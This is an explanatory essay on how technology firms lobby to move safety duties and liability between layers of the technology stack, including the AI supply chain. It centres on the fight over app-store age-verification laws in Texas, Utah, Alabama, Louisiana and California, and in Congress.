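# How technology firms lobby to move safety duties onto other layers of the stack

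## The layers of the technology stack and why firms try to move duties between them

A technology stack is the set of layers of hardware, software and services that together deliver a digital product, from the chips in a data centre to the app a person uses. Different firms usually run different layers, so when lawmakers decide that a product must become safer, they have to choose which firm will do the work and which will pay if something goes wrong. Duty shifting is lobbying for a legal obligation, or the liability behind it, to fall on a layer other than one's own. Technology firms have done this over online piracy, privacy settings and the age of children online, and now do so over artificial intelligence.

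### One product, many firms

A hypothetical fifteen-year-old uses a chatbot on her phone for help with maths homework. Her school chose it and told the class to install it. She downloads it from Apple's or Google's app store onto a phone that runs one of those companies' operating systems. When she types a question, her mobile network carries it to the tutoring company, a small firm that wrote the app but didn't train its own AI model. The firm adds instructions (be patient, don't just give the answer) and passes the text to a model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model runs on computers that a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft rents out. Those computers contain chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made.

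Suppose one evening she stops asking about equations and writes that she wants to hurt herself, and the chatbot's answer makes things worse. Each firm had a different part of the information that someone needed.

| Layer | Who is there | What they can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, TSMC | Who bought the chips |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Which firm rents the computers, and how many |
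| Model | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The model's known failures; often the text, but not who typed it |
| App | The tutoring company | The account and the whole conversation |
| App store | Apple, Google | The account holder and the app's age rating |
| Operating system and phone | Apple; Google with makers such as Samsung | Device settings and parental controls |
| Organisation using the product | The school | The girl's name and real age, and little about the model |

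Upstream layers (chips, cloud, models) supply the others; downstream layers build on them and sit closer to the user. The firms that produce the AI part of the product, from the chipmaker through the model developer and the tutoring company to the school, form its AI supply chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how knowledge is divided along such a chain. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use them. The firms in the middle adapt the model to the setting where harm happens, and they are often smaller and less technically able. The final user understands the use best but may not know about weaknesses found further up the chain. (EU law calls the school a "deployer"; Reed and colleagues use that name for the firm in the middle.) They conclude that putting the whole burden on any one party makes it responsible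 for things it cannot know or control, and that regulators should reach further up the chain. Microsoft paid for the research, but as a cloud and AI supplier it has no obvious reason to want that conclusion.

Firms usually prefer to place a duty on a layer where they have little or no business. Some companies operate in several layers. Google designs chips, rents out computers, trains models, and runs both an operating system and an app store. Apple makes phones and their operating system, and runs the app store for them. Meta has models and very popular apps but no major app store, which helps explain why it has campaigned for age checks at the app store.

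### What a law can ask for

In the tutoring case, a law could make a firm check something (the girl's age, or the identity of a cloud customer), block something (the download, or a dangerous answer), warn her that she is talking to a machine, report the conversation to her parents or the incident to a regulator, or label the app with an age rating. It could also make a firm compensate the family afterwards. Unlike with the other duties, lawmakers would then leave the precautions to the firm and rely on the threat of having to pay damages to make it careful. The law can assign these duties to different firms. The store might check her age while the tutoring company blocks bad answers and the model developer pays for the harm from those that get through. Firms can therefore fight over each duty separately, and a firm may willingly accept labelling if it escapes compensation.

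Moving a duty changes who bears it, while weakening a duty reduces what it requires. A single amendment can do both. Suppose a bill requires the tutoring company to spot conversations about self-harm and step in, and an amendment then moves this duty to the app store. The store cannot read the conversations, so its lawyers will reasonably argue that lawmakers can only have meant it to check the app's age rating. In practice, the amendment has removed most of the duty. Moving liability to a firm too poor to pay has a similar effect. But a transfer can also strengthen a duty, as when an age check moves from an app that only asks for a date of birth to a school that has the pupil's records.

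People who watch AI lobbying closely do not always separate moving a duty from weakening it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked policy experts in early 2024 what a bad outcome of industry influence would look like. Most worried about weak rules or none at all, and one of their examples was lawmakers lifting requirements from the developers of general-purpose models and placing them on deployers. That change moves the duties, but whether it also weakens them depends on what deployers can do.

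### Three motives

The most obvious motive is cost. Checking, testing and reporting take staff and money, and firms lose customers who give up halfway through an age check at sign-up.

A second motive is to avoid knowledge that creates duties. Under some laws, a firm has a duty only once it knows a relevant fact, such as that a user is a child. This standard, called actual knowledge, gives firms a reason not to find out. The second motive can conflict with the first. If the app store checks the girl's age and passes the result to the tutoring company, the company saves the cost of a check but now knows she is fifteen and takes on any legal duties that follow. An app maker may therefore want the store to check ages but be reluctant to receive the results.

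Upstream firms have their own version of this problem, because courts seldom hold anyone liable for harm that nobody could foresee. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses, and compares the developer to telephone makers, who are not held responsible for crimes that people arrange by phone. The argument is serious, but it also rewards developers for not learning how their customers use the model. Wang and colleagues, one of whom works at Microsoft Research, do not excuse upstream firms, because there are few of them and they keep the ability to control the systems they release.

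The third motive is to hurt a competitor. In 1983, the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more, a strategy they called "raising rivals' costs". Suppose every tutoring company must buy the same safety audit for $5 million. A company with 50 million subscribers pays 10 cents per subscriber, and a company with 500,000 pays $10. If the small company has to raise its prices or close, the large one can raise its own price by more than 10 cents and come out ahead. When the rival makes its money at a different layer, the lobbying firm may avoid compliance costs entirely by asking lawmakers to put the duty on that layer.

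It is hard to say how often this happens in AI. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to copy what they already do, so that competitors have to match it. But only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One thought regulatory barriers hardly matter in an industry where a single training run costs a billion dollars. The other said developers had not yet turned their products into a successful business worth protecting, though that could soon change. The motive is hard to prove because a position that hurts a rival usually also saves the firm money.

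### When the duty costs 10 million here and 14 million there

The following numbers are invented. A legislature wants someone to test a tutoring model for harmful advice before pupils use it, and good testing would prevent $30 million in harm. The first draft of the bill gives the duty to the model's developer, which could test the model once for $10 million. Alternatively, each of the 2,000 school districts that use the model could test it for $7,000, or $14 million in total. The developer spends $1 million on lobbyists, and the legislature moves the duty to the districts.

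The developer is now $9 million better off, but society as a whole is $5 million worse off because it has spent $4 million more on testing and $1 million on lobbying.

The districts together have $14 million at stake against the developer's $10 million, but they don't fight back because each has only $7,000 at stake, which would not pay a lobbyist for long. They could share the expense, and such groups sometimes do, but every district would rather the others paid. A developer faces a much harder fight when the other layer consists of one or two very large firms.

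Now suppose that only the districts' cost changes, because what counts as harmful advice depends heavily on pupils' ages and on what their school already does for them. The developer still has to spend $10 million to cover every kind of school, but each district can test for its own pupils for $2,000, or $4 million across all districts. The lobbyists make the same case for the same fee, but this time society gains $5 million. The developer's argument is right in this case, although its motive is the same.

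The third row of the table adds the problem that Reed and colleagues describe. Testing by the districts is still cheap, but the districts do not know about failures that only the developer has seen, so their testing prevents $18 million of harm instead of $30 million.

| Cost if the developer tests | Cost if the districts test | Harm the districts prevent | Developer's gain from lobbying | Effect on society |
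|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $14m | $30m | $9m | $5m loss |
| $10m | $4m | $30m | $9m | $5m gain |
| $10m | $4m | $18m | $9m | $7m loss |

The developer gains $9 million in every row, so a legislator can't tell from its eagerness to move the duty which row describes her case. To find out, she needs to know what the duty would cost at each layer and how much harm it would prevent there. Lawyers and economists call the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider". The people who know those numbers best tend to work for the firms.

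### How a duty moves on paper

Amendments seldom transfer a duty to someone else explicitly. Lobbyists have at least six subtler ways to do this, and all of them would work for the tutoring chatbot.

- Definitions settle whom the law covers. If "operator" means the firm whose name is on the app, the model developer is out. Thresholds and exemptions do the same job: interviewees told Wei and colleagues of attempts to widen the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act and to raise the amount of computing power at which a model counts as advanced. Definitions can also pull a firm in. Under Article 25 of that act, as Wang and colleagues explain, a deployer who substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, becomes a provider in law and takes on a provider's duties.
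- Knowledge standards set what a firm must know before it has a duty. "Knew that the user was a child" lets off many more firms than "should have known".
- Safe harbours protect a firm that meets stated conditions. If the tutoring company may rely on the store's word about the girl's age, then the family must look to the store when the store is wrong, or to nobody.
- The choice of enforcer changes what a duty is worth. A private right of action lets the family sue. If only a state's attorney general can enforce the law, the duty stays where it was but the firm has far less to fear, and the family may bear the loss itself.
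- Contract terms move duties after the vote. The developer can forbid customers to serve anyone under 18, or make the tutoring company promise to cover its legal bills. Lawmakers can ban such terms, and firms can lobby them not to.
- Preemption lets federal law override state law. If a state has put a duty on model developers, and Congress then preempts that law with one that covers only the users of AI, the developers' duty disappears without any vote in the state.

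Where a statute leaves a gap, courts fall back on older rules. One of these, the component parts doctrine, makes the supplier of a part liable if the part itself is defective, if building it into the product makes it defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in that work. Wang and colleagues doubt that courts can apply this doctrine neatly to AI. A brake is still recognisable as a brake inside a car, but a company that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for its own purpose) changes the part itself. A court must then work out whose change caused the damage, which is expensive. The less certain the courts are, the more a firm gains from a clear sentence in a statute.

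### Channels and money

Wei and colleagues give the best inside view of how firms get such sentences. They held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe, and did not approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers ask, came up as an important channel in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over information in 9. These counts show which channels experts notice, but are weak evidence of which ones work. Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

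Agenda-setting matters most for shifting duties. Several interviewees said that companies press for rules on particular uses of AI rather than on general-purpose systems, which places the duties downstream before drafting begins. An AI ethics researcher described the companies' position on awkward uses of their models as "you should regulate it away from us because that's not our thing."

Firms can also lobby through groups that say they represent companies at other layers. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of large corporations, gives examples from Brussels. ACT | The App Association presents itself as the voice of small app makers, but most of its money comes from Apple, whose store those app makers depend on. ACT replied that its sponsors have no say over its positions. The Connected Commerce Council sent members of the European Parliament voting advice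 on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists called these businesses, most did not remember signing. Google funded the council's EU work, a partnership the council says it discloses on its website. A legislator who hears that "app developers" want a duty placed on a particular layer may want to ask who funded the message.

The formal comment process looks less lopsided. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments to American federal agencies on AI rules. After adjusting for length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. So firms do not seem to be overwhelming regulators with citations in these comments. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues found 249 instances of what they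 class as capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape the debate were among the most common, often with the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Press coverage is a poor guide to private meetings, but like the interviews, it points to the importance of framing.

The digital industry spent €151 million on lobbying in the EU in 2025, up from €97 million in 2021, according to campaign groups' figures in Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) reports that the industry's 23 biggest spenders declare €73 million a year, more than the biggest spenders in finance or energy. Meta declares over €10 million, Amazon €9 million and Apple €8 million. Firms declare these figures themselves. LobbyControl suspects that some under-report, and it also found that at least 16 of 189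 entries across all industries looked implausibly high. Google has had 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 election and Apple 257, more than any European company, according to a *Financial Times* count reported in Andersen's *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (2026).

Eleven large technology and AI companies and their trade associations spent $41 million on lobbying in Washington in the first half of 2026, 8% more than a year earlier, according to Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology firm. The model developers OpenAI and Anthropic had no federal lobbyists four years ago, but in the second quarter of 2026 they spent a record $3.17 million between them. *OpenAI and Anthropic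 now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) notes that Anthropic alone now outspends Nvidia.

These totals cover lobbying on taxes, trade and every other subject the companies raise with governments, so they don't separate out efforts to shift duties. The American totals also leave out lobbying in the states. American law makes firms list the subjects they lobbied on, but not the side they took or the amount they spent on each. Finding out which firm asked to put a duty on which layer requires looking at the lobbying on each bill.

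## Age checks at the app store: Meta against Apple and Google

In November 2023 Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, asked Congress for a law that would make app stores get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloaded an app. Several states were by then trying to make companies like Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, check their users' ages. Davis's proposal would give much of that work to Apple and Google, which run the two largest app stores.

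Utah, one of those states, had passed a law in 2023 requiring social media companies to verify ages themselves. NetChoice, a trade association that represents Meta, Google and Snapchat, sued, and a court blocked the law in 2024, according to Deseret News (2026). So Meta was asking for age checks at the app store while its trade association fought them on social media. Meta's support for age checks clearly depended on who would have to do them, though a company could honestly believe that the store is the better place for them.

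### From Louisiana to Congress

The first serious attempt to put the idea into law came in Louisiana in 2024. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that year that a Meta lobbyist had suggested the idea to Kim Carver, a Republican state representative, who added app stores to a bill about children and social media. The state's House passed the amended bill. Apple then lobbied against the addition, and a Senate committee removed it.

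Meta did better the following year. Utah passed the first App Store Accountability Act in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana passed their own within months. Alabama's legislature followed in February 2026 with no votes against. Everett (2026) reports in *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law* that Meta had backed the Alabama bill from the start. Meta's director of youth safety policy, Nicole Lopez, testified for an early version in 2025, and Meta, X and Snap sent legislators a joint letter of support. The three companies had also jointly praised Utah's law when it passed.

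In 2025 Bloomberg reported that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of mostly conservative groups that campaigns for laws requiring app stores to check ages. The alliance's director had told Louisiana legislators that it took money from technology companies but declined to name them. A separate Utah group, the Digital Childhood Institute, was behind Utah's law and helped to write the Texas one, according to Deseret News. Also in 2025, Meta joined Spotify, Garmin and Match Group, the owner of Tinder, in the Coalition for a Competitive Mobile Experience, which wants app stores to check ages and wants limits on Apple's and Google's power over phones. Spotify and Match had already fought Apple for years over its commission on in-app sales, and the age check added to that dispute. Their case fits the motive of hurting a competitor better than most of the evidence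 on technology lobbying does.

In 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, phoned Governor Greg Abbott to ask him to change or veto the Texas bill, *The Wall Street Journal* reported. Apple also added lobbyists in Austin, but Abbott signed the bill. Cook had proposed that parents instead give a child's age when they set up the child's account, according to Sellers (2026) in *A court is weighing whether Texas can require age checks*. Apple would then not have to verify anyone's age or collect the documents to do it.

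The federal version, which has been before Congress since May 2025, drew opposition from ACT | The App Association, the largely Apple-funded group for small app makers. ACT's *The App Association Slams Advancement of Risky App Store Accountability Act* (2026) calls the proposal "Meta's App Store Accountability Act" and describes a six-figure advertising campaign for a rival bill. The group mainly complains that small developers would have to collect and store sensitive data about their users' ages. Apple has its own reasons to pay for that message, but the complaint has some substance, because these laws do not simply move a duty from apps to stores.

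### A fourteen-year-old in Texas

Only Texas has one of these laws in force. Suppose a fourteen-year-old in Dallas gets her first iPhone in December 2026 and wants Instagram.

When someone in Texas creates an Apple account, the store has to put them in one of four age bands: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Anyone under 18 also needs a linked guardian who approves downloads and purchases (Stanciuc, 2026, *Supreme Court won't block Texas app-store age check*). Adults must go through the check too, because the store can't identify children without checking everyone's age. In June, Greenbaum (2026) reported in *Apple's App Store Now Requires Age Verification, But Only In One State* that Texans now had to confirm they were over 18 to download apps for themselves.

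When a girl tries to install Instagram, her father gets a request for consent. Before he decides, the app store has to show him the app's age rating and tell him what Meta does with personal data. His consent covers only Instagram, so she will need it again for a maths app, a weather app and anything she buys inside a game.

Meta must also rate Instagram for the four age bands. It must use the store's system to confirm the girl's age band and her father's consent, then delete the data after the check. If Meta later starts collecting new kinds of data or changes the app's age rating, it must tell the store, which must ask her father for consent again.

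Meta has therefore handed over the awkward job of finding out how old she is, but it now learns that she is between 13 and 15. A firm whose main aim was to avoid knowing its users' ages would not campaign for this. Meta can afford lawyers and engineers to deal with what it learns. ACT's complaint is sound where it concerns developers like the one behind the weather app, regardless of who paid for it. That developer may never have wanted to know that some of its users are children, and if one of them turns out to be under 13, federal children's privacy law may require it to restrict the account and delete data.

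Suppose her father refuses. She can still open Safari, which came with the phone, and sign up on Instagram's website. The Texas law covers downloads from app stores but not preinstalled apps, so it doesn't require anyone to ask him about the browser or the website. If Instagram asks for her date of birth, she can type a false one.

If a legislature put the duty to check ages on Meta, that duty would apply to a user's Instagram account however she reached it.

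### Who can enforce the laws

Velasco, Allmann and Kuhn (2026), in *Bill Study*, compared the state and federal versions for Virginia's legislature, which was considering its own bill. All the versions use the same basic design of age bands, linked accounts and parental consent. They differ most in what happens to a firm that breaks the rules.

| Law | Takes effect | Who can enforce it | Other differences |
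|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 6 May 2027 | Harmed minors and their parents, by suing | Covers preinstalled apps; has no rating system for developers |
| Texas | In force | Private suits, and the state under its law on deceptive trade | Covers new accounts only; leaves out preinstalled apps |
| Louisiana | 1 July 2027 | The attorney general, with penalties up to $10,000 per violation | Gives firms 45 days to fix a violation; lets developers rely on the store for parental consent |
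| Alabama | 1 January 2027, and 1 October for existing accounts | The attorney general | Covers preinstalled apps; protects stores that verify ages in good faith |
| Federal bill | Pending | The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | Covers only stores with over 5 million US users; protects developers with a safe harbour; overrides state laws |

In Alabama, the attorney general decides whether to act against Apple or Google and also writes the rules on how to verify ages. Utah's law gives its attorney general no say in either and lets families sue. Todd Weiler, the state senator who sponsored it, told Deseret News that the companies are "terrified of the private right of action." They have some reason to fear it. Under Virginia's bill, which would also let families sue, a family could recover at least $1,000 per violation plus lawyers' fees, so a store that failed to get consent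 for 10,000 children, once each, could owe $10 million before fees. But a family has to discover the violation, find a lawyer and show that the violation harmed the child. An attorney general can investigate without waiting for any of this.

As first passed, Utah's 2025 law allowed private suits and let state agencies enforce some parts. In February 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta, sued to strike down the law on First Amendment grounds, even though Meta had campaigned for laws of this kind.

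The legislature responded by removing the state's power to enforce the law. A federal court normally blocks a state law before it takes effect by ordering officials not to enforce it, but Utah no longer had officials who could. Texas had designed its 2021 abortion law similarly, and the Supreme Court mostly refused to let clinics challenge that law in advance. On 21 April 2026 Utah's attorney general's office confirmed that no government body could enforce the app store law. CCIA withdrew its complaint the same day, and its president, Matt Schruers, said the complaint had "achieved its objective."

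Weiler also called it a victory, and he seems to have the better claim. The association's members no longer face enforcement by Utah's regulators, but parents can still sue them, and they have lost their chance of a ruling before the law takes effect. A store that thinks the law is unconstitutional will have to wait until a family sues to argue this, and pay damages if it loses. The legislature also extended the law to preinstalled apps and to accounts opened before it takes effect, and delayed its start by a year, to May 2027.

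### The courts in Texas

The state can enforce the law in Texas, so CCIA had someone to sue. CCIA and Students Engaged in Advancing Texas, an advocacy group, both sued in October 2025. On 23 December, just over a week before the law was due to start, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it while the case was pending. Cobler and Nguyen (2026) report in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* that he compared the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door, then ask a parent's permission before a teenager could enter and again before she could buy a book.

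Pitman found that the law was probably not narrow enough to satisfy the First Amendment, because it covers nearly all apps and most apps contain speech that children have a constitutional right to see. Earlier in 2025 the Supreme Court had upheld another Texas law, which requires age checks on pornographic websites, but that law restricts material that children have no such right to see.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended Pitman's order in late May 2026. It thought Texas would probably show that Pitman had made a mistake, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. The law took effect and Apple began checking ages. CCIA and the students then asked the Supreme Court to restore Pitman's order, and on 6 July the Court refused in two brief, unsigned orders.

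The justices decided only that Texas could keep enforcing the law during the appeal. They gave no reasons and did not take up the First Amendment question, though some headlines made the decision sound like a verdict on the law.

The appeal reached a three-judge panel on 4 August. William Peterson, the Texas solicitor general, argued that an app store is more like a shopping mall than a bookshop, and that the law regulates contracts between children and technology companies whatever an app contains. Sellers reports that Peterson asked the panel to send the case back to Pitman with that guidance. Judges apply a much stricter test to laws that single out speech for its content than to laws that restrict speech only incidentally, so Texas will have a far easier time if the panel accepts his account. The panel had not ruled by early December 2026. Its ruling will concern only the temporary block,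 and Pitman will probably still have to decide whether the law is constitutional after hearing the full case.

The contract argument has some merit, because every app has terms of service and American law has long let minors back out of most contracts. Weiler says other businesses already respect this principle and that his law extends it to app stores. But nearly everything a person reads or watches on a phone comes with terms of service. If a state may require a parent's signature wherever there is a contract, it can require one for almost the whole internet.

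### Alabama and Washington

In October 2026, CCIA also sued Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, in federal court in Montgomery. According to *CCIA Files Lawsuit Arguing Alabama's App Store Law Likely Violates First Amendment* (Jones, 2026), the association again argues that the law makes everyone hand over personal data to reach lawful speech. It also argues that requiring developers to sort their apps into age categories forces them to speak, which the First Amendment also restricts.

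CCIA may have a harder time in Alabama than it did before Pitman. The Eleventh Circuit, whose decisions bind federal judges in Alabama, has let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's use of social media, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. CCIA can answer that Alabama's law covers almost every app, while Florida's is about social media, a difference that persuaded Pitman. No judge had ruled on the Alabama suit by early December.

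Marshall is still gathering ideas for the rules. Everett reports that Marshall has asked parents and companies how to judge age-verification methods, how long stores should keep the data and how to stop children getting round the checks. He will take answers until 8 January 2027, a week after the law starts. Until he finishes, stores can use methods already on the market.

The federal bill has moved slowly. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it by only 26 votes to 23 on 5 March 2026. At the same session, the committee approved another child-safety measure, Sammy's Law, by 36 to 16, according to its *Full Committee Markup Recap*. An Alabama sheriff was still urging Congress to pass the app store bill in September (Burch, 2026, *Sheriff Paul Burch*). The bill would override the state laws and give families no right to sue, so Utah's parents would lose the power that Weiler thinks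 the companies fear most. Apple and Google would have to check ages across the country, but only government lawyers could enforce the law against them. Meta and other developers would get a safe harbour.

The House has meanwhile passed a separate bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It would require online platforms to adopt reasonable policies against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) quotes Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who expects platforms to start checking ages even though the bill doesn't explicitly require it, because they would have to protect users they know are minors. It would be convenient for these platforms if app stores had already checked users' ages, so Meta's interest in store-level checks could grow if Congress gives platforms more duties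 of their own.

### One check or a check on everyone

Supporters of store-level checks argue that a teenager with five social media apps would have to prove her age five times if each app did its own check. The store could check once and pass on the result, so one company would handle her documents instead of five. Such documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that an intruder had breached one of its outside contractors and obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age.

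The saving depends, though, on which apps would otherwise have to check ages. Compared with a law that puts the duty on social media companies, a store-level law cuts the teenager's checks from five to one but adds a check for a grandmother who uses her phone only for the weather and the bus timetable. Many people in a state are in her position. Apple has made the same point about people who only want sports scores.

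Opponents base their case on this breadth. Velasco and colleagues reject the comparison, sometimes made by supporters, to a shop that asks for identification before selling alcohol, because the shop checks only customers who want alcohol, while the app store must establish every user's age. The store must then ask a parent to approve each app a minor wants, even if the parent would happily let a seventeen-year-old choose his own. Some conservatives object too. Patriot Voices told the Supreme Court that the Texas law intrudes on parents' relationships with their children, according to MediaPost's *App Store Restrictions Violate Parental Rights, Conservative Group Argues* (2026).

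In August 2026 Velasco and colleagues, two of whom work for the Virginia legislature's technology commission, tested these arguments against the available research. They thank Google, Amazon, CCIA and NetChoice for information, along with child-safety advocates and the office of the senator behind Virginia's bill, but not Meta. The list leans towards the opponents, but Velasco and colleagues take most of their evidence from academic studies and public agencies.

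They conclude that a store-level check can protect children only if the store has accurate information about the account holder's age and each app's content, and stores do not reliably have either at present.

App stores check the age of the account holder, but people share devices. If a father verifies his age on the family tablet and installs an app, his nine-year-old can open it later. Estimating age from a face is least accurate near the legal boundaries, where accuracy matters most because a few months can move a child from one age band to the next. Official documents are more accurate, but many teenagers have none. Researchers at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, whose technical review the Virginia study draws on, think no system could stop every minor without also shutting out a substantial number of adults.

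The second condition fails because developers rate their own apps by filling in a questionnaire, and nobody independent checks the answers before the app goes on sale. On Google Play, rating authorities can overrule a developer, but they mostly rely on spot checks and complaints. One five-year study of that store found hundreds of leading apps whose ratings did not at first match their content. Developers also have a reason to seek a low rating, because a higher one shrinks the audience. The father in Dallas may therefore read the rating carefully, approve the app and still be wrong about it. Store-level laws make these ratings matter much more but don't make them more accurate. Velasco and colleagues want outside auditors to check them.

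The browser route is harder to close, because an app store cannot detect which websites people visit. Virginia's bill also leaves out developers who distribute their own app from their own website, because it defines an app store as a place that offers other companies' apps. How many teenagers would use these routes is unknown. When Louisiana required age checks on pornographic sites, people searched less for the sites that complied and more for those that didn't. Teenagers whose parents have refused them Instagram have a stronger reason to look for another way in than most of the adults affected by Louisiana's law had.

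Her father might also approve every request. People who face constant requests for consent tend to approve them without reading, as many do with cookie notices. Only 47% of parents in a 2025 survey used parental controls on smartphones, and use was lowest among parents whose children had the most screen time. Some parents had asked their children to help set up the controls. Velasco and colleagues found no evidence that settles whether a compulsory request would reach parents who ignored the optional controls or teach them to tap "approve" without looking.

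### What happened in Australia

The best evidence on age checks in practice comes from Australia, which has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales surveyed adolescents before the ban and again three months after it began, when more than 85% of respondents under 16 still had access to the restricted platforms.

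Few of these children had needed to get around an age check, so this does not prove that children can beat every kind. Two-thirds of respondents had encountered an age check, most commonly a question asking how old they were. Between 54% and 68% kept using the accounts they already had. In a separate survey of children still on the platforms, only 4% to 5% had used a VPN (which disguises a user's location) or a similar tool. Most had needed no workaround because the platforms had never identified them as underage.

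Australia put the duty on the platforms, so the survey doesn't show how well app stores would do. Meta's supporters could reasonably use it to argue that platforms are bad at checking ages and that somebody else should do it. An opponent could reply that the platforms used the weakest method available, which Australia's regulator had already called insufficient, and that companies may not try very hard when successful checks lose them users. Before the ban, a trial for the Australian government covered 48 providers of age-checking technology and found no major technical barrier, although no single method suited every purpose. The platforms seem to have failed mostly for lack of effort, which a legislature could address with penalties instead of moving the duty.

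App stores have weaker reasons than social media companies to let children through, because they don't depend on showing them advertising, though they do earn commission on what children buy. But the most common way children got around Australia's social media ban was to keep accounts they had opened before it began, and the same approach would defeat the Texas law, which exempts existing app store accounts. Utah and Alabama have closed this gap in the text of their laws.

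### Where the store is in a good position

Purchases are different because the store usually takes the payment. It has a record of what the child is buying and whose card will be charged, and it can hold the sale until a parent responds. The harm is also easier to document than most. In 2014 Apple agreed to refund at least $32.5 million to settle a federal complaint about purchases children had made without their parents' consent.

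Velasco and colleagues suggest that stores should ask parents only about apps that are rated above the child's age band or involve purchases. A fourteen-year-old could then install a free maths app without asking her father, who might pay more attention to the requests he did get. This would answer much of the complaint about consent fatigue, though the store would still have to check everybody's age. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a phone confirm its owner is over 18 without revealing a name or date of birth. Google and the European Commission have both deployed versions, but few people use them yet.

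Cost is a weaker objection than Apple's lobbying might suggest. Apple, Google, Samsung and Amazon have all built tools that pass on users' ages or ask for parental consent, but they switch them on only where a law requires it. They have already paid for most of the engineering, so offering the same tools in another state would cost relatively little, although wrong decisions and stolen documents could still cost them a great deal.

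Velasco and colleagues advised Virginia not to require any particular model for now. They found no state that could show its law had made children safer, partly because most of the laws have not yet taken effect. None of the laws requires app stores to publish how many requests parents refuse or how many downloads the checks stop. Texas could therefore enforce its law for years without learning whether it works, and other states would have no results to guide their own laws.

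## Age signals from the operating system: the rival proposal

While Apple and Google fought the laws Meta wanted, each offered legislators a smaller duty. The phone or app store would send apps an age range, called an age signal, and the apps would decide what to do about it. California enacted a version of the idea in October 2025, though on terms neither company had proposed.

### What Apple and Google offered

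Apple went first, in February 2025, when *Helping Protect Kids Online* (2025) announced a tool that lets an app request a child's age range from the phone. The range comes from the child's Apple account. The app receives it only if a parent agrees, and never receives the birth date. An app that needs stronger proof, such as a passport, still has to collect it from the user.

Apple argued that age checks belong with the few apps and websites that host adult content. It compared the app store to a mall, where a shop checks the age of customers who buy alcohol but nobody has to give the mall a date of birth to reach the food court. Texas's lawyers later also compared the app store to a mall, to defend the law Apple opposed. The comparison illustrates the privacy concern well but reflects Apple's control over its store less well, because Apple inspects every app before it goes on sale, takes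 a commission on many purchases, and already holds an age for many of its customers.

Google published its proposal on 12 March, days after Utah's legislature passed the first app store law. In *Google’s legislative proposal for keeping kids safe online*, Ghanem (2025) accused Meta and other companies of trying to "offload their own responsibilities" onto app stores. Under Google's framework, only developers whose apps might be risky for minors would request an age signal, and the user or a parent would have to agree. The developer would then be responsible for suitable protections, because "developers know their apps best." Ghanem is right that an app store can't hide a stranger's messages inside Instagram or turn off Instagram's recommendations.

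The framework would also ban personalised advertising to under-18s. Google says it has long disallowed this, so the ban would mainly affect its competitors.

Pluribus News' *Check I.D* reported in 2025 that Ohio's legislature was considering a bill based on Google's framework, while ACT | The App Association ran advertisements against the Meta-backed bills in three other states.

### A fourteen-year-old in California

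California's Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043), signed by Governor Gavin Newsom, takes effect on 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 1043* (2025) reproduces the signed text. Suppose a mother in Fresno buys her fourteen-year-old daughter an iPhone in January 2027.

1. During setup, the phone asks the mother for the age or birth date of its main user. She types it in, and nobody checks it.
2. Apple's operating system converts the answer into one of four ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult.
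3. When the girl downloads and opens Instagram, Meta must request the signal. It learns that she is between 13 and 15.
4. The law now treats Meta as knowing her age range, even if Meta ignores the signal.
5. Meta must use what it knows to comply with other laws that protect children.

A company that breaks the rules can owe up to $2,500 per affected child if it was negligent and up to $7,500 if it acted intentionally. Only California's attorney general can sue.

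| | Texas law | Google's framework | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the age is established | The store verifies it | The store uses an industry-standard method | The account holder types it in |
| Who receives the age range | Every developer | Developers of risky apps, with permission | Every developer |
| Parent approves each download | Yes | No | No |

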